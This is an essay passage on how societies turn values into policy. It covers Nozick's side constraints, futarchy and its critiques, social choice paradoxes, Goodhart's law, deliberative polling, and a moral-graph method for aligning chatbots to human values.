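Neither list of examples shows how often experts fail, because both writers picked cases that suited them. But the exchange counts against a broad version of the argument from ignorance. Crowds who object to a policy may know something the planners have missed, as in Brazil, or they may be wrong, as they were about smallpox vaccination. Their resistance is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that an unseen danger exists. The Phillips curve is an awkward example for anyone who wants less calculation, because economists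 explained the failure by building better models, and many countries responded by giving more power to unelected experts at central banks, within limits the public could check.

Weyl and Alexander also have more in common with Ana than with Tom. They disagree about which decision procedures lead to good results, but neither would defend one that reliably led to bad results. Weyl at least worries about how a society finds out that its rules have stopped working. Hayek offers little help with this, because a long record of success doesn't show whether conditions have changed. Public debate before a decision might reveal a problem sooner than the results would, but people also have to be willing to change their minds when the results arrive.

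### Rights that do not depend on results

Tom could reject all of this help, because he never said that banning cloning would work out best in the long run. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known modern account of why some limits on action might hold regardless of results in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

Nozick considers a mob that will kill people and burn their homes unless the authorities punish someone for a crime that has enraged it. The authorities could frame an innocent person. If the goal were to minimize rights violations, they should do so, because one violation would prevent many. Nozick calls this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. He thinks rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations. The authorities may try to stop the mob in other ways, but they may not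 frame anyone.

Nozick's reason is that people are separate. Someone may choose to suffer at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, and the same person benefits. A society isn't a person who can make this kind of trade. When officials sacrifice one citizen for others, that citizen gets nothing in return. Nozick thinks that using people in this way fails to respect the fact that each is a separate person with only one life.

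Unlike the arguments from time inconsistency and ignorance, this one means openly accepting worse outcomes. In the earlier example, 10 million children each have a 5 in 10,000 risk of dying with a vaccine and a 10 in 10,000 risk without it. A government that follows Nozick could offer the vaccine but not force anyone to have it. If the parents of 4 million children refuse, 4,000 of those children will die instead of 2,000 (ignoring any protection that vaccinated children give to others). The government could have prevented 2,000 deaths by making vaccination compulsory, and its defence is that it had no right to do so. People may find that defence convincing or appalling, but more evidence about the vaccine would not refute it.

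The same example shows that Nozick's argument supports little of the resistance to vaccines. It gives parents no reason to refuse a vaccine that lowers their own child's risk of dying. It also gives Tom little help with cloning. Side constraints protect people from what others do to them without their consent, but the couples and the clinics have consented. The cloned child hasn't, but no child consents to being born, and this one is as healthy and happy as any other. Nozick wanted a state that did little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, so he would probably have thought the ban itself violated side constraints. Tom needs a different principle, such as a duty not to make people by copying others, and he has to explain why couples who don't accept it should have to follow it.

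Nozick also left open whether a side constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe. If the authorities may frame one person to save a million but not to save ten, someone has to say where the limit lies. A preference with such a limit is closer to that of the reluctant participants in Baron's vaccine experiment than to Tom's. The limit makes the constraint easier to accept, but it is hard to explain why the number matters when people are separate individuals whether there are ten of them or a million.

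### Why care about a rule that makes people worse off?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts that anyone should care about such rules for their own sake, because he thinks morality should serve people's interests and not the reverse. He argues that if a moral rule serves people's welfare overall, a consequentialist can endorse it too, and can better explain why it matters. If it doesn't, he thinks people should agree to replace it with one that serves them better.

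The first half of the dilemma is stronger than it may seem, because Chappell doesn't want people to calculate before each decision. He can accept everything in this section about commitment and fallible judgement, and tell officials never to frame an innocent person because officials who think they are allowed to will cause disasters. He suspects that many self-described opponents of consequentialism see that such rules are valuable but wrongly assume that a consequentialist would have to break them. That may well be true of people who have a useful rule in mind, but it isn't true of Tom.

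For the second half, Chappell asks what people would choose if they did not know which position they would be in. Suppose a mob will kill ten people unless the authorities frame an eleventh person, who will be executed, and that doing so would have no other bad effects. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would have a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the authorities refused and a 1 in 11 chance if they went ahead. Any prudent person would prefer that they go ahead. Chappell finds it strange to impose a protection on people out of respect for them if they would all rather give it up, as long as everyone else did too.

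Kaplow and Shavell's theorem raises the related difficulty that a rule giving weight to anything besides welfare can leave everyone worse off. Chappell's argument goes further, because the innocent person in his case does lose. Everyone would have been better off only in expectation, before anyone knew who would be framed.

That is also the weak point in his argument. The person the authorities have chosen can reply that nobody ever made this agreement. The fact that you would have accepted a bet yesterday doesn't entitle anyone to collect your stake today. Some of Nozick's sympathisers would add that a rule against sacrificing people gives all eleven the valuable status of people whom others may not use. Chappell answers that most of the eleven would prefer the status of people whom others may rescue. He is probably right about what they would prefer, but Nozick never claimed that rights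 are whatever people would choose without knowing who they are. For anyone who rejects that view of rights, the dilemma assumes what it needs to prove, namely that a rule can have no point except to improve people's lives.

Chappell's question is much harder for Tom than for Nozick. Authorities who refuse to frame someone can name the person they are protecting. If cloned children are healthy, their parents are happy and nobody else is harmed, Tom can't name anyone he is protecting by opposing cloning. He can say only that cloning is wrong. But Chappell's solution is that people should agree to replace rules that make them worse off, and Tom also has a vote on whether to replace them.

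## Can a society agree on goals and leave policies to the evidence?

Tom can vote for the ban because his parliament votes on policies. Some reformers would ask people only what they want policies to achieve, then use officials, formulas or betting markets to work out which policies would achieve it. Tom's view of what clinics should be allowed to do would then matter only if it became one of the goals.

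### Why officials might be a special case

The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, argues that officials should judge policies by their effect on people's welfare, even if this is a bad way to run a private life. Nobody wants a friend who has no favourites, calculates the effects of every kind gesture and would break any promise if the total benefit were large enough. Goodin thinks these habits are virtues in an official. A tax inspector shouldn't have favourites, and a minister who follows his heart without considering the results is irresponsible. Goodin repeats R. M. Hare's judgment that the worst thing about the British and French action in the Suez crisis of 1956 was how little thought had gone into it.

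Officials also know less than private individuals do about the people their decisions affect. They mostly know averages and totals. A seat belt law will trap a few people in burning cars when they would otherwise have been thrown clear, but nobody can say in advance who they will be. Officials know only that the law will save more people than it kills. They therefore have to choose general rules, which Goodin thinks is good because people can plan around a general rule and apply it without much supervision.

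This makes some standard objections to utilitarianism less serious. One is that it demands too much, since a person who tries to relieve a famine may have to give up nearly everything while their neighbours do nothing. A government can make everyone contribute. If relief costs $10 billion, a million willing donors would have to pay $10,000 each, but 100 million taxpayers would pay only $100 each.

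Another objection is that a utilitarian would frame an innocent person to satisfy a mob, or kill one patient to give the organs to several others. Goodin answers that if a government did this as a policy, people would find out and everybody would worry about being next. This answer is weaker than it looks, because if hospitals killed 100 people a year for their organs and saved 500 others, each citizen's risk of dying would fall. People who cared only about that risk should feel safer. Goodin's answer depends on people fearing a doctor who might kill them more than they fear kidney failure, or avoiding hospitals altogether. Both seem likely, but the first is close to the omission bias that Baron hopes to correct in decisions about vaccines.

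Goodin's argument also doesn't quite establish its conclusion. Most people agree that officials should be impartial and take care over results, but it doesn't follow that only results matter. An official who follows Kant and never lies is also impartial, and Weber's responsible politician weighs consequences but sometimes refuses on principle to go further.

Goodin argues more directly against Tom. He thinks it is perverse for a government to keep up a burdensome practice that does nobody any good, and wrong to impose the burden on people who refuse it. He applies this to citizens in their public role as well as to officials. But he makes an exception for ideals that people share, because pursuing those satisfies everyone. Goodin could accept the ban if the whole country agreed with Tom, but the couples who want to use the clinics don't.

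Richard Ngo suggests in *Utilitarianism and its discontents* that people already reason by consequences when they think about large-scale policy. He divides moral intuitions into three groups. Social intuitions, about kindness and honesty, suit relationships. Breakfast in bed, for example, would be less welcome from a partner who made it for the benefit of society. Societal intuitions are firm rules, such as those against theft and murder, which stop people from doing whatever they can persuade themselves is for the best. Policy intuitions cover high-stakes decisions that the usual rules don't settle, including which rules to have. Ngo thinks many disputes in moral philosophy come from setting these groups against each other when each has its own domain.

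This is a neat way to reconcile Ana's politics with ordinary decency, and it resembles Greene's advice to reason about consequences when moralities clash. But Ngo offers no data on how people think about policy, and the experimental results are mixed. Bartels's students came to favour vaccination once they could compare both decisions, but many opponents of the gasoline tax in Baron and Jurney's experiment thought it would do more good than harm. People may use policy intuitions when someone lays the options side by side, which politicians rarely do.

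### Putting results on one scale

An official who judges by results needs a way to compare a shorter journey with a longer life. Cost–benefit analysis usually does this in money, by estimating what people would pay for each benefit or to avoid each harm. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so $10 million is the "value of a statistical life". The computer scientist Peter Eckersley points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a measure of this kind. Britain's National Health Service instead counts quality-adjusted life years, so ten years in a state of health that people rate at 0.7 count as seven.

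How much people would pay for something depends partly on how much money they have. A rich commuter may offer more to save ten minutes than a poor one can afford to pay to avoid an illness. Suppose a city can build either an express road or a set of clinics, and its richer half has three times the income of its poorer half. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Gain to richer half | Gain to poorer half | Simple total | Total if gains to the poor count three times |
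|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express road | 100 | 10 | **110** | 130 |
| Clinics | 20 | 60 | 80 | **200** |

The road is the better policy if every dollar counts equally, and the clinics are better if a poor person's dollar counts three times. Goodin gives a reason for such weights. The more of something people have, the less they usually gain from a little more, so an extra dollar does more for a poorer person. A common formula sets the weight equal to the ratio of incomes raised to a power η, where η measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 1, the weight here is 3. The two policies tie at a weight of 1.6, which corresponds to an η of about 0.43. Economists can estimate η from how people behave, for example when they buy insurance. But someone may want to favour the poor by more than this because they think it is fair, and evidence about behaviour can't settle whether they should.

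Some economists would build the road anyway and use taxes to compensate the poor. If the richer half gave the poorer half $55 million of its gain, it would keep $45 million and the poorer half would have $65 million, so both would do better than with the clinics. Goodin mentions a test proposed by the economists Kaldor and Hicks, which a policy passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers. The possibility of compensation is a good argument for building the road only if the tax is raised too.

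Governments can also ask people how their lives are going, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10, and choose the policies that raise the average. This avoids counting rich people's wishes more heavily, but someone has to decide what a good life is. In 2015, the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued that officials should adopt no theory of well-being and instead promote what the people affected see as good for themselves, which might be pleasure for one person and excellence for another. Haybron and Tiberius mean people's values, not whatever people want at the moment.

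Respect for citizens is a strong reason to accept this, but an official who knows only averages can't tailor a policy to each citizen's idea of a good life. Goodin would have officials focus on basic interests such as health and income, which are useful whatever people's aims. The two approaches support the same policy in most decisions, because people with very different aims still share basic needs such as clean water. Neither approach gives Tom what he wants. Haybron and Tiberius count only his values about how his own life should go, but his objection to cloning is about what other people do.

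### Betting on policies

Goodin leaves it to officials to predict what a policy will do. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks governments are bad at this. He blames much of the difference between rich and poor countries on foolish policies, and says some people usually had good reasons to oppose them at the time. He thinks putting those people in charge wouldn't help, because they might start serving themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people betting their own money would predict which policies would raise it.

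Here is how it might decide the cloning bill, with invented prices.

1. The representatives define an index from 0 to 100 that combines income, health, leisure and reported happiness. An independent agency will calculate it in ten years' time.
2. The organisers open two markets. In the first, a contract will pay $1 for each point on the index if the bill becomes law. In the second, a contract will pay the same if the bill fails.
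3. People trade. Someone who expects the index to reach 63 with licensing will buy in the first market at any price below $63. Trading settles at $62.40 in the first market and $61.10 in the second.
4. The first price is clearly higher, so the bill becomes law.
5. The organisers cancel every trade in the second market and return the money. If the index is 64 in ten years, people who bought in the first market at $62.40 gain $1.60 per contract. If it is 60, they lose $2.40.

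Cancelling bets is essential because nobody can observe what the index would have been if the bill had failed. It lets people bet on each possible future, and the market settles only the bets about the one that happens.

Hanson has reasonable evidence that markets forecast well. Racetrack odds have beaten the predictions of racing experts, orange juice prices have improved on official weather forecasts in Florida, and a betting market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. People who know little tend to stay out of such markets or lose their money. But these markets predicted things that the bets did not control, and traders found out fairly soon whether they were right. Traders betting on a national index ten years away would get much less practice.

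No country has tried futarchy. Most of the recent activity is in organisations whose members govern them with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes great interest among these organisations and mentions Butter, a project that has built working versions. Blockchain projects including Optimism and MetaDAO have held trials. These trials can show whether people will trade and whether the software works, but they are a much easier test than a country would be, because holders of the same token largely want it to gain value, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can sell. *Delegation and Participation* also warns that a few people might design the markets, and so decide which values they serve, even if the members approve the design in a routine vote.

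The carmaker Ford tried something similar in the mid-2000s. Traders bet on how well new car features would do in market research, and a bet counted only if the company tested the feature. According to the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, the cheaper contracts were priced too optimistically. This may be because traders expected managers to test a feature only if they saw some merit in it. Someone who thought a feature was silly would still pay a fair price for a bet on it, because the bet would count only if better-informed people disagreed.

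### Do the prices show what a policy would cause?

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight thinks this kind of problem undermines the whole scheme. A conditional price reflects what traders would expect if they *learned* that the government had adopted a policy, which may differ from what the policy would cause. Statisticians write the first as E(W | A), the expected welfare W given that A happens, and the second as E(W | do(A)). For example, people with high vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low vitamin D, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin does little. Similarly, if a president declared a no-fly zone in another country's war, traders would raise their estimate of the risk of nuclear war, partly because of the no-fly zone itself and partly because they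 had learned that the president was inclined to take risks.

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision and no official's mood can affect it. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contracts, pay $1 for each of those contracts if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bought contracts on the other coin.

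Coin A is slightly better. But suppose somebody will reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will shoot up and its contracts will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. Someone who pays *x* for a contract on B can therefore expect

0.59 × 1 + 0.41*x*

which is more than *x* whenever *x* is below $1. Buyers can hardly lose, so they should pay far more for the worse coin.

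Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in 2025, on the prediction site that gives *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* its title. Traders did bid B far above A. By the end, the prices were sensible again, since everybody knew which kind of coin B was, so this market would still have chosen well. Dynomight then described a harder version. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends without warning and an equal chance that somebody reveals coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first, so a buyer of B can expect

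½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41*x*)

which equals *x* at about 74 cents. Coin A is worth 60 cents, so if trading ends before anyone reveals coin B, the organisers flip the wrong coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both prices are badly biased, but he thinks a well-run market can avoid the bias, which arises only when new information arrives after prices form and then affects the decision. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the moment of decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the right moment will be, each day can have its own markets, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that a government could randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that the markets favour, so that traders would have cases in which a rejection didn't reflect the state of the world. This would block some good policies,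 and Hanson admits that the estimates for adopted policies could still be biased.

His remedies work for the coins, where one fact matters and everyone knows when it will come out. In a country, thousands of traders each know something the others don't, and when a market approves a policy, each of them learns something about what the rest believe. One of Dynomight's readers defended futarchy on this point, arguing that people will overpay for a policy only while they expect a refund if it turns out to be bad. As their own bids bring it closer to adoption, they risk being stuck with it, so they stop. If that is right, the market may misprice policies with little chance of adoption and still pick the best one. When Dynomight asked whether prices would in general settle on what a policy causes, Hanson wouldn't commit himself, saying only that traders and decision makers should use the same kind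 of estimate. That seems a weak basis for governing a country, though it is enough to justify using such prices as advice, which Dynomight also supports.

Traders might also profit by getting a bad policy adopted. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can gain this way. Suppose one policy would bring the index to 70 and already trades at $70, while a second would bring it to 65 but trades at $40. The first is correctly priced, so nobody can make money from it. If a trader buys contracts on the second until its price reaches $71, the government adopts it. The trader has paid about $55 per contract on average and will receive $65, and the index ends up 5 points lower than it would have been under the first policy. Other traders could stop this by selling, but only if they know enough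 and act in time.

Always choosing the highest-priced policy doesn't reliably reward honest forecasts, but *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a partly random rule that can. Every policy must have some chance of adoption, and the payments must make up for how small that chance is. The best-looking policy could have a 99% chance, but in about one of every hundred decisions the government would have to carry out a policy it expects to be worse, and explain this to the people it harms.

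### Can people agree on a measure?

Even if forecasts were perfect, a society would still have to choose an index to forecast, and people disagree about what it should contain. Suppose three equally large groups of voters each rank the options for what the index should mainly measure.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Health | Income | Nature |
| **Group 2** | Income | Nature | Health |
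| **Group 3** | Nature | Health | Income |

Two groups out of three prefer health to income, two prefer income to nature, and two prefer nature to health. Whatever the country chooses, a majority prefers another option. If it votes between two options first and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the way rankings are combined doesn't avoid this kind of trouble. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society and also meet three conditions. The conditions are that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's ranking always prevails.

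Agreement is still possible under Arrow's theorem. Many sets of rankings produce no circle, and Eckersley notes that the theorem depends on not comparing the strength of one person's preferences with another's. If group 1 cares a great deal about health and the others have only weak preferences, adding up the strengths gives a clear answer. Goodin thinks rough comparisons of this sort are good enough for politics. People judge every day whether someone else is worse off than they are. But if a vote counts for more when the voter feels strongly, voters have a reason to exaggerate.

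### Who is the measure about?

The cloning bill raises another difficulty, because some children will exist only if it passes. Their lives would raise an index of total welfare, but they would raise an index of average welfare only if the children were better off than average. Relying on either index can lead to terrible choices. Total welfare is lower in a society of 10 million people at a welfare of 80 than in one of a billion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. If 1,000 people live at 100, adding 10 people in agony at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 1,000 happy people at 90 lowers it to 95, so the average favors adding the people in agony.

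Eckersley describes proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that every ranking of populations leads to at least one such result. The simplest proof uses four populations, illustrated here with invented numbers.

| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| **P** | 1,000 people at 90 |
| **Q** | The same 1,000 at 91, plus 999,000 people at 1 |
| **R** | 1,000,000 people at 2 |
| **S** | 1,000,000 people at 3 |

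1. Q is no worse than P, because the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q, because it is perfectly equal and almost everyone has more.
3. S is better than R, because everyone has more.
4. P is at least as good as S, because a society with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three claims imply that S is better than P, and the fourth contradicts this. Each seems reasonable alone, but at least one is false.

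Eckersley writes mainly about machine-learning systems, but he also applies the argument to bureaucracies that follow fixed formulas and to measures such as the value of a statistical life. He recommends building doubt into the measure rather than simply giving up the least attractive claim, because philosophers and voters disagree about which one that is. If one of the four claims must be false, their chances of being false add up to at least 100%, so at least one claim has a 25% or greater chance of being false. An official could also decline to rank some of the populations. At least two comparisons must stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it.

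Leaving some comparisons open is honest, but it leaves unclear what to do when a decision depends on one of them. Eckersley suggests responses such as asking for human judgment, looking for a clearly better option or doing more research, and calls none of them ideal. Open comparisons are a particular problem for futarchy, because traders need a definite number to settle their bets. A country could run markets on several indexes and adopt only policies expected to raise all of them, but this would leave many decisions to ordinary politics. These puzzles matter much more for policies on fertility, climate change or cloning than for a seat-belt law, which hardly changes how many people will ever live.

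### When people aim at the measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control, as happened with the Phillips curve. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader point that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Suppose the welfare index includes a yearly happiness survey. Posting everyone a cheque the week before the survey might raise the index by half a point, while clean water in a poor district might raise it by only a third of a point but do far more good. Accurate markets would favour the cheques, and better traders would find such tricks faster. Hanson wants the agencies that measure welfare to be independent and to check each other's work. This protects against false figures, but an accurate figure can still become a poor measure of welfare.

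Ngo sees a more basic problem than bad surveys. Whatever quantity a society tries to maximise will probably be highest in some extreme situation that almost nobody wants. For example, the surest way to satisfy as many preferences as possible is to raise children who want nothing more than to have their books in alphabetical order. Ngo concludes that a rough idea of welfare, tied to lives like those people lead now, is safer than an exact one. Goodin is less worried about shaping what people want. He thinks that people who talk themselves into wanting whatever is easy to get will find little satisfaction in it, but that planners may be able to use schools and other institutions to encourage wants that are easier to satisfy. Planners with that power would be choosing other people's values, and an index of satisfied preferences would give almost any choice a high score if people ended up with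 wants that were satisfied.

### What if the goals are bad?

Tom could also get his way under futarchy. Hanson's longer article, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, lets the measure of welfare include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. If Tom's side won the election, it could deduct 2 points from the index whenever cloning was legal. In the earlier example, the price with licensing would fall from $62.40 to $60.40, below the $61.10 without it, and the bill would fail. If Tom would accept no benefit in exchange for legal cloning, his side would have to deduct all 100 points, and the traders would have nothing left to predict. A constitution could forbid such deductions, but somebody would then have to decide which values may enter the index. Kaplow and Shavell raised the same objection when Chang wanted to ignore some preferences.

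Hanson doesn't claim to solve this. He says futarchy could lead to extreme socialism or to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would achieve it. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he said he wanted to change how governments gather information but "leave the value part alone". Others have tried to improve that part, for instance with deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their views.

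Leaving it alone can do harm even when every voter judges by results. Suppose the town that pours solvent into the river adopts futarchy, with an index that covers only its own residents. Traders correctly predict that a ban would take up the townspeople's time without benefiting them, so the ban fails, and the village downstream loses far more than the town saves. A cost–benefit analysis of the town alone would also reject the ban. Goodin's impartial officials would support it only if they counted the villagers as part of the public they serve. More accurate prices wouldn't help the villagers, because the traders were already right about the index, and the townspeople had voted to leave the villagers out of it.

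## Can discussion and better questions turn raw preferences into guidance?

The townspeople who left the village out of their index may never have thought about what a million tins of solvent would do to it, but an election counts their votes anyway. Some reformers would still use people's values to guide policy, but would first give them a better chance to form those values, or ask them better questions about them. Others doubt that a large society will ever share enough values to guide it, and look for fair ways to make decisions without such agreement.

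### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it and discuss it with others who disagree. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large example called America in One Room.

1. The organisers recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from across the United States, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions but took no part in the discussions.
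2. The participants received briefing materials with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked these for accuracy and balance.
3. In September 2019, the participants spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. They talked in groups of about 13, with moderators who kept their own opinions to themselves, and each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
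4. At the end, 523 participants rated the proposals again in confidential questionnaires. Nobody had to vote in front of the group or reach a consensus.

Twenty-six of the proposals sharply divided Democrats from Republicans. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of these, while the control group hardly changed. The table gives average ratings for three of the 26 before and after the weekend.

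| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admit fewer refugees** | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| **Keep protecting immigrants whose parents brought them illegally as children** | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| **Adopt a Green New Deal** | 3.49 → 2.96 | 8.08 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these are big changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. But on the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly, possibly by chance.

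People who started at 0 or 10 seem to have changed even more. Republicans who had given 10 to requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return gave it 6.6 on average after the weekend. But someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, so part of the drop may be ordinary inconsistency in how people answer. Among Democrats who started at 10 on the Green New Deal, the average rating fell to about 8.6, but the average for all Democrats hardly changed, so others in the party must have raised their ratings.

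As in an ordinary poll, the ratings don't separate people like Tom from people like Ana. If experts convinced everyone that cloned children would be healthy, only people like Ana would have a reason to change sides. The discussion would have corrected a false belief, which would at least make the outcome-independent preferences easier to see. It might also change the minds of a few people like Tom. Inbar and colleagues found that opponents of modified food respond to moral arguments in particular, and a couple with a fatal inherited disease could ask Tom what is wrong with their having a healthy child.

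Most of the changes didn't last. Fishkin and colleagues combined the ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. The long-term effect on policy views appeared to vanish once the researchers compared participants with the control group.

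In October 2020, however, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the weekend, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. But they had been slightly more liberal and better educated than the control group from the start, so the weekend may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each participant's vote from their initial characteristics. Participants still favoured Biden more than predicted, mainly those who had started slightly left of centre.

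Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions don't matter much if the purpose is to advise a government, which can use the judgments people reached while the arguments were fresh. That is reasonable, but millions of people who weren't in Dallas still have to be persuaded by the advice of 523 who were. Small assemblies have sometimes managed this. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, and two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of about 160 recommended a new voting system, but 58% of voters backed it in 2005, short of the 60% it needed. Even the Irish result doesn't show that voters had thought the issue through as the assembly did, since many may have already agreed with its recommendation.

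### Asking what people pay attention to

A deliberative poll still asks people to rate policies. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead ask people about choices they have made in their own lives, to find values that could guide an AI chatbot's answers to hard questions. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, which matter to that person for more than practical reasons. If you are looking for a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, but only your wish for somewhere intimate reflects your values.

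They tried the method on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a parent asks what to do about a 10-year-old son who spends all his time at his computer and refuses to do his homework.

1. A chatbot asks the participant what it should consider in its answer. Suppose the participant says that the boy needs discipline. The chatbot asks about a time when the participant helped somebody become more disciplined, and what they paid attention to.
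2. The chatbot summarises the answers on a "values card". One card from the trial, *Inspiring Discipline*, lists role models, strategies and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined work. Another, *Igniting Curiosity*, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest and chances to guide them towards their passions.
3. A language model writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In this case, the person realises that they wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a better way to get there. Other participants say whether the person in the story has become wiser.
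4. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from discipline to curiosity for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows together form the "moral graph".

Participants agreed on this arrow, but not on one between curiosity and a healthy family environment. Someone who moved from one to the other would be deciding that something else mattered, rather than finding a better way to get what they already wanted.

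To find the best-supported values, the researchers used PageRank, a formula developed to rank web pages. A value gets a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If one person thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, both judgments help D. Klingefjord and colleagues hope this will let a large group discover expertise without choosing experts in advance. In 60 of the interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. *Informed Autonomy*, the value that came up most often in these interviews, rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

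The whole process typically took 15 minutes and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even though others had often judged a different one wiser. The arrows formed only one small cycle of the kind that causes problems for majority voting.

These results are encouraging for such a quick process, but they show that people liked the graph, not that the values at the top are wise. Each participant judged three stories, so the trial produced about 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average. The language model also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A good check would be to show other participants an equally appealing story about a parent who starts with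 curiosity and learns the importance of discipline.

### Why a slogan does not count as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish ideological commitments from values. They define an ideological statement as one that aims to justify one social or political arrangement over another, such as "Defund the Police". They give the example of someone who says that organisations without hierarchies are right and hierarchical ones wrong. This person may value listening to people who have little power, think that large hierarchies are inefficient, or have picked up the view from friends. A chatbot can't infer from the statement alone which of these is true or how to act on it.

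They also expect cards to be harder to manipulate than slogans. A speech can get thousands of people to repeat a phrase, but only someone who has made choices by a value can easily describe what it leads them to notice. People with conflicting slogans may also have compatible values. In the trial, people whose first answers were highly ideological were as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

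One interview shows what this can leave out. A Christian woman said that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she described being frightened when she thought she was pregnant. It then offered her a card called *Religious Adherence*, about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot said the card was specific to her, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians".

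Her original claim was about what is right for everybody. The card turned it into a claim about helping each person live by their own faith, which she had explicitly rejected. Other participants then judged a still milder value, *Faith-anchored personal growth*, to be wiser. A chatbot that talks to people of every religion may need a value like this. But saying that the process uncovered what she really meant is misleading, because she meant, at least in part, that abortion is wrong whatever anyone's faith says.

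Tom's interview would go similarly. His statement "Cloning should be illegal" is ideological by this definition, as is Ana's "cloning should be legal". The interview might produce a card about welcoming children as they are and not treating them as products. The card wouldn't have to concern outcomes, so the method filters out views about what the law should be, whether or not those views depend on outcomes. A chatbot could use the card to advise one couple and give another couple different advice, but a parliament has to pass one law for both. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are about who wins, and for those they suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote.

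### From chatbots to institutions

All three belong to a larger group that wants to apply the idea to companies, markets and governments. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that institutions lose information about what people value as it passes from one level to the next. Someone may join a social network for meaningful connection, but the network measures how much they use it, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. These measures don't distinguish an hour of compulsive scrolling from an hour with an old friend. Schools have a similar problem when politicians argue about how to raise test scores and nobody asks whether children are becoming more creative.

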